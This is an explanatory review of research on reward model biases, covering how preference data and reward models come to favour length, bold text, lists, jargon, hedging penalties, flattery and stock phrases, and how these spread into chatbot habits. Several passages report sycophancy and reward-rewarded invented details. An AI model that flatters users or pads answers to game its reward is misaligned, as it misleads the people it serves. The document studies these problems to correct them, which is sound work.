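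Words like "delve" do not appear among the features, but this is weak evidence that raters were indifferent to them. The method used only 32 features to describe every difference between responses, so it would miss a preference for one word. On average, the features recovered about two thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, but only 30% in HH-RLHF. Preferences for particular words could explain part of the remainder.

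Raters can also prefer or reject a feature for reasons that the reward model may fail to learn. In Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability had a 34-point lower win rate. Hostility to the subject is unlikely to explain this, since three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the users' questions. For instance, when someone asked what to wear to a formal event, the chatbot recommended renting the outfit to be eco-friendly. The raters' choices were reasonable, but a reward model trained on them might also penalise sustainability when the user had asked about it, just as it might reward "You're absolutely right" in reply to "Yes please".

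Movva and colleagues also showed that reversing a small number of judgements can change a reward model. LMArena voters tended to choose responses that complied with harmful requests over refusals. When the researchers reversed the 1,000 choices that showed this tendency most strongly, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, while its other scores stayed about the same. A developer who had identified the choices decided by a catchphrase could reverse them in the same way.

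### Raters and users

In 2024 the investor Paul Graham complained on X about an email that contained "delve", which he called a sign of ChatGPT. Pulse Nigeria reported responses from Nigerians, including the novelist Elnathan John, who objected that people do use such words in real life. If the raters were people like John and the users were people like Graham, the reward model would have accurately learned the raters' preferences, but those preferences would not have represented the users'.

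A developer could show the same minimal pairs to new groups of raters and users to find out whether the two groups differ in taste or the reward model is wrong. If the raters choose the phrase as often as the reward model predicts and the users reject it, the reward model is accurate and the developer needs different raters. If the raters reject it too, either the reward model is wrong about their preferences or raters' taste has changed since the original judgements. Juzek and Ward suggest hiring a more varied group of raters or rebalancing the data afterwards.

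However, no choice of raters is neutral. Wu and Aji's crowd workers and experts agreed barely more than they would have by chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement). In Community Alignment, raters strongly preferred lists to paragraphs overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. This preference also varied with age, education and gender, so demographics plausibly influence taste in words too. Even if the raters represented a chatbot's users well, training it on their average preference would give the 18% lists they don't want.

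Collecting judgements from users would not fully solve the problem either. LMArena's voters are users, and they favour heavy formatting and penalise refusals. Single comparisons also don't measure how annoying repetition becomes, so someone paid to compare two abstracts may pick the more polished one, yet complain about "delve" after a month of using the chatbot.

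## Testing reward models for length and formatting bias

Experiments with raters show which of two responses people choose. To link those choices to a chatbot's habit, researchers must also measure what the reward model learned from them and how training with that reward model changed the chatbot. Researchers have made all three measurements for response length, so the evidence on length is the standard for judging claims about phrases. Length is an unusually easy case, though, because every response has a length and a program can count it.

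### Length, from the data to the output

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied response length using three preference datasets. WebGPT contains answers to open questions, Stack contains technical answers from Stack Exchange, and RLCD contains dialogues. They trained a reward model on each dataset, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with RLHF.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
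|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | Human raters | Users' upvotes | Generated automatically |
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The human raters only slightly preferred longer answers, not much more than the 52.4% preference that Juzek and Ward found for word-rich abstracts, but the scores of the reward model trained on their choices correlated closely with length. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently each reward model ranked every training pair. Most pairs received two similar scores, which means the model had learned little from them. When the model ranked a pair confidently, it usually favored the longer response,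 whether that ranking was right or wrong. Length was easy to learn, so the model relied on it in place of qualities that were hard to learn. A distinctive word is also easy to detect, so a reward model might exaggerate a slight preference for it in the same way, but this experiment did not test words.

The last row of the table comes from sorting responses into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards before and after training within each bin. A gain within a bin cannot come from greater length. For WebGPT, that gain was 0.02 out of a total of 0.82, or about 2%. This figure is uncertain because few responses after training were as short as those before it. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, gains within bins made up 15% of the total, so length still explained most of the gain.

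Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a score based only on length, which peaked at a chosen number of tokens. Judges simulated with OpenAI's models preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to those of the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary RLHF. On the other two datasets, the length-only reward did one point better than the learned one. The simulated judges may have favored length themselves, but that can't fully explain the results, because when the researchers took the longest of eight responses from the SFT model, the WebGPT answers were longer than those from length-only training, yet won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out padding by repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to gain length, which means that rewarding one surface feature can change others.

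Balancing the data by length only partly removed the bias. The researchers discarded pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer response won as often as the shorter one. The correlation between reward and length nearly vanished on Stack and WebGPT, but on WebGPT the reward model's accuracy also fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

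### Lists, bold text and "Sure"

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, extended the tests to formatting. They took chatbot responses that contained a feature, made copies without it, and had GPT-4 Turbo and six open preference models compare 200 of these minimal pairs for each feature. An unbiased judge would choose the version with the feature about half the time. The table gives the results for GPT-4 Turbo and two of the open models. FsfairX is a standard Bradley-Terry reward model, and ArmoRM scores several qualities separately before combining them.

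| Version with the feature preferred | GPT-4 Turbo | FsfairX | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5% | 95.5% | 98% |
| List | 75.8% | 68.5% | 50.5% |
| Emoji | 86.8% | 15% | 55% |
| Link | 87.3% | 64.5% | 27% |
| Affirmative opening | 88.8% | 59.5% | 28.5% |

An affirmative opening such as "Sure, here are…" is close to a catchphrase, and some judges favoured it while others disfavoured it. A chatbot's overuse of "Sure" therefore does not show that a typical reward model favours the word. These percentages also do not measure how much a feature raises the score. A reward model that always scores bold text 0.01 points higher would choose it 100% of the time, as would one that always scores it 1 point higher, but training would amplify the two bonuses very differently.

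In the paper's most useful experiment, Zhang and colleagues traced a bias from the preference data to the reward model. They removed every pair containing the format they were testing from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They then added a few pairs in which the formatted version was marked as the winner, and trained a reward model on the mixture. With no added pairs, the reward model chose the version with a list 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when added pairs made up 0.14% of the data (about 100 pairs at most), and to 77.5% at 0.7%. For bold text, added pairs at 0.7% of the data raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

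They next used a reward model with both biases to train a version of Llama 3 8B that had been through SFT only. Before this training, 0.4% of the model's responses contained bold text. That share rose to 4.2% with a single round of DPO, and to 26.9% with three smaller rounds that used the same number of prompts in total. The share of responses with lists rose from 27% to 44.8% with one round and 55.6% with three. In the three-round version, the model generated new responses for each round and DPO used the previous round's model as the reference, so the effects could compound as the theory predicts.

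In minimal pairs, the reward model chose the version with bold text 83% of the time and the version with a list 80% of the time. But over the three rounds, the odds of bold text rose about 99-fold, while the odds of lists rose only 3.4-fold. If the exact formula applied, the bonus for bold text would have been nearly four times the bonus for lists.

This is strong evidence that a handful of pairs can bias a reward model, but weaker evidence that those pairs caused all of the later rise in the chatbot's formatting. In a related test on Llama 3 8B Instruct, even the reward model without the added pairs increased the use of bold text and lists. Another published model, trained from the same SFT version on preference data with no planted bias, used bold text in 41.5% of its responses.

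Deleting the pairs with this formatting is not a good solution either. The reward model still chose bold text 57.5% of the time after every example of it was removed, and removing all pairs with bold text or lists eliminated 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues did better with a reward model that produces two scores, one for quality and one for format. Training penalizes any correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting, and only the quality score is meant to be used afterwards. This reduced the preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy. But bold text, which is more common than many catchphrases, was so rare in the data that many training batches contained none, and the method worked well only after the researchers regrouped the pairs.

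### Newer reward models penalize verbosity

By 2026 the length bias had reversed in some tests. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined four recent reward models that rank at or near the top of a public leaderboard and an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct attempt a set of school mathematics problems 100 times each, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same model then rewrote the correct solutions to average 477 words. An unbiased reward model should rank the correct solution above the incorrect one as often with the longer version as with the original.

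| Correct solution ranked above the incorrect one | Concise | Verbose | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length. Its 84% accuracy on verbose solutions came from choosing the longer text. The four newer models instead often ranked a concise wrong solution above a verbose correct one.

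Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to overcorrection, since the developers of the newer models had curated their data to remove the preference for verbosity. This is plausible, but the study did not compare reward models trained with and without the curation. The rewriting may also have made the solutions worse in ways other than length. On RewardBench2, a general benchmark of reward models, the newer models' scores still rose with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47 (0.61 for DeBERTa). Longer answers may be better on that benchmark, so this result is compatible with the reversal. A developer testing a reward model for length bias has to specify the task.

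### Hedging and the style of particular models

Fein and colleagues also tested a fixed phrase by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before answers to questions from four benchmarks. When only the correct answer had this hedge, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9 points for DeBERTa to 31 for the smallest Skywork model.

The reward models penalized hedging in wrong answers as well as correct ones. The penalty might be defensible for a correct answer, because a direct answer is more useful, but a hedge improves a wrong answer. On the mathematics questions, the Skywork model based on Llama scored a wrong answer higher with the hedge than without it in only 0.7% of cases. Reward models can therefore penalize a few words heavily, largely regardless of context.

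The study found a subtler sensitivity to the style of particular chatbots. The researchers measured how probable each of 4,800 responses was under one language model, compared with the median for nine others. A high value means the response resembles that model's writing more than the others'. The correlations between this measure and the reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher rewards to text that resembled Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The Skywork model based on Llama gave lower rewards to text that resembled Llama 2's.

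If a reward model favours one family's style, training on its scores could spread that family's catchphrases to other chatbots. The correlations do not establish this, because text that resembles Qwen's may also be better in other ways, and the measure covers all the words in a response.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

The corrected figures in the table come from a change to the reward model's internal state, which requires no retraining. A reward model's last layer calculates the score from the numbers in its hidden state, h. Fein and colleagues averaged the hidden states for verbose correct solutions, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents verbosity. The correction then removes the part of every hidden state that lies along p:

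$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Suppose the last layer subtracts 0.5 points for each unit along p, and a verbose solution lies 3 units further along p than a concise one. The verbose solution then loses 1.5 points relative to the concise one for its verbosity. The correction sets both solutions to zero along p, which removes this 1.5-point difference. The same procedure works whether the reward model favours length or penalizes it, and it also nearly eliminated the average penalty for hedging. The length correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

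It works for length because the hidden state represents verbosity largely along one direction. In the four newer models, a simple classifier could distinguish verbose from concise solutions with an AUC above 0.99 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). After the researchers removed a single direction, the AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.77.

Sycophancy is different because agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with one who is wrong look much the same in the hidden state, so removing the direction for agreement reduces both. In one set of questions, the correction cut the larger Skywork Qwen model's rate of endorsing a user's wrong answer from 37% to 16%. But it also cut the model's rate of agreement with users who were right from 57% to 17% in cases where the model would otherwise have chosen wrongly.

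Fein and colleagues classify model style as equally resistant, arguing that it comes from many sources, depends on the prompt and is mixed up with content. Their evidence is weaker here, because removing one direction brought the style classifier close to chance accuracy in four of the five models, much as it did for length.

A single catchphrase is probably more like the hedge than like sycophancy, so this correction might work on it. "You're absolutely right" could be an exception, because a direction calculated from that phrase might also contain the reward model's information about whether the user was right.

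### Benchmarks, penalties and overcorrection

Developers and benchmark designers now control for length and format in several ways. AlpacaEval, which compares a chatbot's answers with those of a reference model, has a length-controlled version that uses a regression to estimate how often the chatbot would win if both answers were equally long. RM-Bench, a test of reward models, varies style and correctness separately. The better answer has the more elaborate style in its Easy comparisons and the plainer style in its Hard ones. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that suppressing ten internal features associated with Markdown formatting raised six reward models' accuracy on the Hard comparisons by an average of 7.3 points.

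During training, a developer can subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each character, or estimate the effect of length by regression and subtract that. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) shows that such a correction can overshoot. The regression correction lowered the reward model FsfairX's accuracy on RM-Bench's Easy comparisons from 88% to 60% and raised it on the Hard ones from 50% to 80%. The model went from favouring the elaborate style to penalizing it, yet its overall accuracy stayed at 71%.

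The choice of benchmark can also encourage overcorrection. Shinoda and colleagues used another reward model, with a length penalty, to choose training pairs for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The chatbot's answers became 28% shorter than without the penalty. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.5% to 44.5%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have kept the penalty, but its ordinary win rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2%.

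Correcting one bias can also create another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct against the Llama-based Skywork reward model, with and without a length penalty. The strongest penalty shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens. It also raised the model's stated confidence in its answers from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left both confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

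The likely reason is that hedges add length. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is about nine tokens long, and at the strongest setting the length penalty deducts 0.72 points for those tokens. An outsider who noticed the model's new confidence might infer that raters had rewarded a confident tone. This reward model did penalize hedging in Fein and colleagues' test, but that didn't visibly affect the chatbot's confidence until the researchers added the length penalty.

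Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none was published with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. They also proved that scores on a fixed set of responses cannot determine whether a correction has done this, even if the true quality of every response is known. The same corrected reward model can improve one chatbot and harm another, depending on the reference model. Developers therefore have to train a chatbot with the corrected reward, or at least use it to select among the chatbot's responses, and then measure features other than the one they corrected.

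As with the disappearing em dash, a 2026 model may give terse answers because its developer penalized length, even if the raters preferred longer ones.

### The links still missing for phrases

Singhal and colleagues measured length bias in the preference data, the rewards and the outputs of the same systems. The evidence on "delve" and "underscore" instead combines word counts from Llama and ChatGPT with the preferences of participants who had no part in training either model.

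A phrase is hardest to find in the preference data. Any pair of responses with different lengths can be used to test for a length preference, but Peng and colleagues found "not X, but Y" in only 161 of the responses in Tülu 3's 272,000 pairs. Even a clear association between the phrase and the preference labels would not prove that the reward model uses the phrase. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found ten surface patterns associated with particular labels in a dataset for training text classifiers, then edited the patterns out of the texts to see whether the classifiers' predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the patterns, while RoBERTa, trained on the same data, relied on six.

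Minimal pairs, responses that are identical except for one phrase, can show whether the phrase itself changes the reward, as it did for "Sure" and "I'm not entirely sure." To explain a particular chatbot's catchphrase, though, researchers would need to test the reward model used to train that chatbot, because even the direction of a bias can differ between reward models.

Showing that rewarding a phrase makes a chatbot use it would require the kind of experiment that Peng and colleagues proposed, in which training runs differ only in the preference pairs that contain the phrase. The results for lists and bold text suggest that a few hundred added pairs might be enough to bias the reward model. Researchers would also have to control for length, which could confound results for any phrase, including "rather than".

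## Testing reward models for bias in wording and tone

Making a response less flattering requires rewriting it, whereas a program can remove bold text without changing the words. To test reward models for bias in wording and tone, researchers have used language models to rewrite responses, scored one-word answers, and asked language models to suggest which features to test.

### Jargon, flattery and vagueness

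*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many general claims in place of a few specific ones). In the paper's example, a user asks about the health benefits of exercise. The plain answer mentions healthy blood pressure, the jargon version uses "hemodynamic homeostasis", and the sycophantic version opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!"

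To make each pair, the researchers had a language model rewrite a response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove that feature. They compared the two rewrites and left out the original. If the rewriting model also polishes the prose, it does so in both versions, so the effect on the scores should roughly cancel.

They then calculated two figures for each feature. Let Δs be the score of the exaggerated version minus the score of the other, and let h be 1 if most of three human judges chose the exaggerated version and 0 otherwise. Over N pairs,

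$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\Delta s_i > 0\}, \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\mathbf{1}\{\Delta s_i > 0\} - h_i\right|$$

Skew is how often the reward model prefers the exaggerated version, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. The human judgements cover 100 pairs per feature.

Four reward models trained on the same public dataset, from the developer Skywork, scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs and the verbose one higher in 60.1%. Their choices on structure differed from people's in only about 15% of pairs, because people liked the lists too. For vagueness and jargon, which the reward models chose much more often than people did, the choices differed in more than 50% of pairs. A strong preference in a reward model is therefore not enough to show that the model fails to reflect its raters'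 preferences.

The reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time, so on average they did not overvalue flattery. But they disagreed with people on 40.6% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choices, so they had learned little about when people welcome flattery.

Three chatbots acting as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave different results, choosing the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time. A reward model fitted to choices that favour flattery 80% of the time would give it a bonus of ln 4, or about 1.4, and at β = 0.1 the exact formula would multiply the odds of flattery by about a million. In this test, at least, AI judges favoured phrases like "You're absolutely right" more than human judges did. The pairs can't isolate the effect of that phrase, though, because the sycophantic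 version in the example also calls the question "insightful" and the benefits of exercise "truly amazing".

### Where the preference for jargon came from

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one response in a pair had a list, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model that fitted the jargon figure exactly would give jargon a bonus of about 0.18, enough to multiply its odds by six at β = 0.1. But the jargon imbalance is small enough to be uncertain. If 500 of the 2,500 pairs differed in jargon, the margin of error would be about 4.4 percentage points, as large as the imbalance.

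On the rewritten pairs, the presence of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. So the reward models tended to favour features that people mildly disliked. The gap was especially clear for jargon. Responses with jargon were chosen more often in the training data, but jargon did worse with people once the rewriting had isolated it. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when little else differs. It is also possible that jargon in ordinary responses comes with real expertise, which raters were choosing instead.

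To reduce the reward models' biases, the researchers took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and trained the models on the new pairs. They mixed in ordinary comparisons to keep the data from becoming too artificial. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length.

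It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not overvalued either feature, and the new pairs trained them to treat a response with the feature as always worse. A developer who wants to correct a bias this way first needs to know how much people like the feature. Penalizing "You're absolutely right" in every context, for example, would also penalize it when the user is right.

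Researchers can also test a reward model by rewriting text in another dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) lists comparisons in which a reward model reversed its choice after the text was rewritten in African American Language. Scores can therefore depend on the variety of English, which must be true if the theory about Nigerian raters is correct, but these results are not evidence that any reward model favours Nigerian English.

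### Scoring every one-word answer

Pairs like these only test features that somebody has already thought of. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided this limit in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* by using ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were built on Google's Gemma 2, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, or Meta's Llama 3, which has about 128,000.

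Two reward models from the same developer scored words differently. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to "LOVE", "felicity", "sonder" (a word coined in 2012 for the realization that strangers have lives as complex as one's own) and "wonder". The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code.

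Both models also gave very low scores to some words for groups of people, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately in rejected, unsafe responses in the preference data, and that the reward models learned to penalize the words themselves. If so, reward models could also learn to favor a word because it appears mainly in good responses.

To compare the reward models with people, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where visitors have made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement averaged 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors. Ignoring ties, two reward models put about 78% of pairs in the same order, and a reward model and the visitors about 65%. Five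 of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one put "Sports bra" first, and ArmoRM put the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first. The visitors are not a representative sample, so the low agreement with them is less informative than the disagreement among the models.

The researchers also checked whether reward models give higher scores to common English words. Positive words tend to be common, so the researchers repeated the test while controlling for each word's emotional value. The table shows how many of the ten models gave significantly higher scores to more frequent words.

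| Question asks for | Frequency alone | Emotional value held constant |
|---|---|---|
| The best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| The greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| The worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Most of the apparent bonus for frequency in the "best" question was therefore a bonus for positive words. In the "worst" question, the frequency bonus remained after controlling for how positive the words were. Christian and colleagues compare this bonus to the human tendency to like what is familiar, and suggest that it may contribute to generic chatbot prose. This fits the typicality account described earlier and, like that account, has trouble explaining "delve" and "underscore", which are rarer than their synonyms.

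### From one word to a long response

A one-word answer shows how a reward model scores that word as an answer to the question. "Delve" would be a poor answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, even if it earned a bonus in the middle of an abstract. Even the score for "love" depends heavily on the surrounding text. Christian and colleagues used an optimization algorithm to search for high-scoring sequences of two or three tokens on the smaller Gemma model. "LOVE" scored 9.0 between the marks for bold text and 4.6 without them. The 4.4-point difference is more than six times the gap between the model's highest-scoring token and its twentieth or so.

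Longer searches produced text that no chatbot would write. One high-scoring answer to "What is the best thing ever?" was a jumble that praised "authentic Love" and ended with "Cheers friend!" More than one of these strings contained friendly closings and congratulations, so the reward model might score such phrases higher. But the search can produce combinations of tokens that never occurred in the training data, and a reward model's scores are least reliable on such text. The researchers present the search as a demonstration and did not repeat their main tests on longer text.

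A more informative version of the exhaustive method would keep all but one word of a long response fixed and score the response with every possible word in that position. A researcher could then see whether the response scores higher with "underscores" than with "shows", and repeat the test on many sentences. This would measure the bonus a word gets in the contexts where chatbots use it.

### Preferences inherited from the base model

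A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, so its scores may reflect what that model learned before it saw any preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, followed up the contrast between "love" and "freedom" with two lists of words from psychology. One list covers agency, or the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills"), and the other covers communion, or relationships with others ("friends", "love"). Across 54 variants of the question, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than reward models built on Gemma did. When the question asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed.

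The Llama and Gemma instruct models showed the same contrast in the probabilities they gave to these words, and so did the base models. The researchers then treated the difference in log-probability between two models as an implicit reward, as in DPO, and weighted it to ignore tokens that neither model would write. When they subtracted the Gemma model's log-probabilities from the Llama model's, this reward was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model.

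To test whether preference training removes the difference, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct with the same data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In runs on another dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of the gap, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from the Llama and Gemma models after 100,000 pairs. A published pair of reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though their developers had used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

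A reward model may also inherit a bonus for a word from its base model. It may score the word highly because its base model assigned the word a high probability, even if raters have no preference for the word and the preference data is perfectly balanced. If the inherited bonus is proportional to log-probability, the formula is the same as in the typicality account, and training narrows the chatbot's choices even if raters don't prefer familiar text. An experiment with human raters could not detect this cause.

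The effect may be stronger for catchphrases than for values. Preference data can correct an inherited preference only if they include relevant comparisons, which can be scarce, as they were for "not X, but Y" in Tülu 3's data. Training on such data provides little signal for changing the reward model's initial score. This remains a conjecture, because Christian and colleagues measured words for values in one-word answers, and nobody has run the same controlled comparison on stylistic words.

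### Using a language model to search for biases

The newest method has a language model read responses and their scores, propose what the reward model might be rewarding, and test each proposal on rewritten pairs. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, applied it to the Llama-based Skywork reward model that strongly penalized hedging in Fein and colleagues' tests. They counted a feature as a bias if it raised the average reward but a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the version without it.

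Their search works in rounds. For each of 20 topics, a language model proposes features that seem more common in high-scoring responses. A second model adds each feature to existing responses, changing as little else as possible. The researchers keep the features that the reward model favours most and the judge favours least, have a language model write variations on them, and test again. After five rounds, they test the remaining features on new prompts, using rewrites by models from three companies.

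This left 17 candidates in seven topics, and ten passed a stricter final test. Two of the 17 are stock phrases: ending a reply about Python code with "Hope this helps!" and beginning a reply about politics with "As an AI, I provide objective analysis". Others include unsourced quotations attributed to officials and claims to learn continuously from conversations. In a separate test, adding invented details to answers about events that never happened raised the reward by 2.5 points on average, but the judge preferred those versions only 16% of the time.

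The strangest candidate feature was triple spacing between words. One sampled response contained a typing error, so the language model proposed spelling mistakes as a feature. The reward model penalized spelling mistakes and repeated words, but it gave a bonus to a later variation, triple spacing. Wang and colleagues would probably not have thought to test for it themselves.

The method depends on which features appear in the sampled responses. In a test of the first step, the researchers added an artificial bonus for openings such as "Sure" or "Certainly". The language model could identify the feature even when random noise was much larger than the bonus, but it did best when the sample included plenty of responses both with and without the feature. A phrase that appears in almost every response, or almost none, is harder to find, although later rounds can find it. None of the sampled responses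 that the researchers checked contained "Hope this helps!"

Their definition of bias also depends on the judge. If Claude shares a reward model's preference for a phrase, the search discards that phrase as harmless. Since the AI judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests favoured flattery far more than people did, the search could miss the phrases that annoy users most. It could also mistake a harmless phrase for a bias. One candidate was a suggestion that a distressed believer in a conspiracy theory talk to a mental health professional, which some readers would consider good advice.

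### Polished words for plain ones

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain a reward model's choices. For each pair of responses, this model suggests behaviours that might account for the difference in score. A second language model adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score if the explanation is right, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. Explanations that pass both tests become the chosen examples in a round of DPO, and those that fail become the rejected ones.

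After this training, 45% of the explanations for one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, passed both tests, compared with 38% of GPT-4o's explanations. About 25% would pass even if edits moved scores up or down at random. But a behaviour that passes repeatedly across many pairs is unlikely to do so by luck.

The researchers derived six suspected biases from 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. One is padding, which repeats the same content at greater length. Another is "polished prestige style", which is the closest to the usual complaint about "delve". For example, it changes "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%". The other four are repeating the user's own details back, mentioning adjacent topics, sounding more decisive ("should" for "can"), and adding precise but unsupported statements of confidence.

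Some of these explanations seem to conflict with the same reward model's broader preferences. For example, He and colleagues also found that it favours direct answers with little unnecessary commentary, which seems to contradict a bonus for padding. Each explanation probably holds for some prompts and not others. Wang and colleagues found this pattern with lists, which earned a clear bonus from the Skywork reward model in how-to guides but not across a broad mixture of prompts. A bonus for "anticipate" might likewise apply in business emails but not in casual conversation.

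He and colleagues then tried to remove the six biases by adding them to rejected responses, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues had done. To check whether extra training alone explained the gain, they trained another copy on the same amount of general preference data. The table gives scores for RM-Mistral-7B on two tests of resistance to superficial features.

| | Before | General data | Targeted data |
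|---|---|---|---|
| RewardHackBench, overall | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RewardHackBench, style only | 72.0 | 75.7 | 75.1 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |

General data produced about 70% of the overall gain on RewardHackBench but only a fifth on JudgeBiasBench. In the style category, the targeted data did no better than the general data for any of the three reward models tested. So the discovered biases were useful for training, but there is no sign yet that correcting them makes a reward model less sensitive to style in particular.

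### What the rewritten pairs really compare

The rewriting studies all depend on pairs that differ in only one feature, and their own examples show that this is hard to achieve. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example for length, the longer answer adds that exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day and that it lowers cortisol. A reward model might score it higher for the extra information rather than the length. Replacing "healthy blood pressure" with "hemodynamic homeostasis" adds jargon but also makes the answer harder to understand, so the pair tests jargon and clarity together.

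Wang and colleagues took the most care to check that their rewrites changed only the intended feature. They used three rewriting models and counted a bias only if it appeared with at least two of them. They also had GPT-5 mini grade the pairs for unnecessary changes, and had a language model guess the changed feature from the pairs alone. Most grades were 9 or 10 out of 10, and most guesses were right. A language model could still miss a subtle change that affects the reward model's score.

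Fixed phrases largely avoid the problem, because a program can append "Hope this helps!" to a thousand responses without changing another character. Testing them takes less work than testing tone, and the results are easier to interpret.

### From a bonus in the reward model to a habit in the chatbot

All the results in this section come from reward models that anyone can download. In 2025, Christian and colleagues wrote that no major laboratory had openly released one. The Allen Institute for AI has since done so, and Fein and colleagues tested one of its reward models, but those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini remain private. Open reward models differ enough that it is risky to guess what the private ones reward. Two from the same developer ranked "love" and "freedom" in opposite orders as the greatest thing ever, so a bonus for polished wording in RM-Mistral-7B is weak evidence about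 OpenAI's reward models. It does show that preference training can produce such a bonus.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a bonus may also have no visible effect if the chatbot almost never writes the text that would earn it. Triple spacing earned about 0.4 points in one round of their search. At β = 0.1, a bonus of that size multiplies the odds of the rewarded text by about 60. If the reference model used triple spacing in one response in ten million, the trained model would use it in about six in a million, and in practice RLHF might never sample one to reward. The same bonus would raise a closing phrase from 0.1% of responses to nearly 6%.

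Skew alone is not enough to predict the result either. Similar preferences for bold text and lists led to very different increases in their use. The average score differences that Wang and colleagues report are more useful, but a prediction also needs β and the reference model's starting rate.

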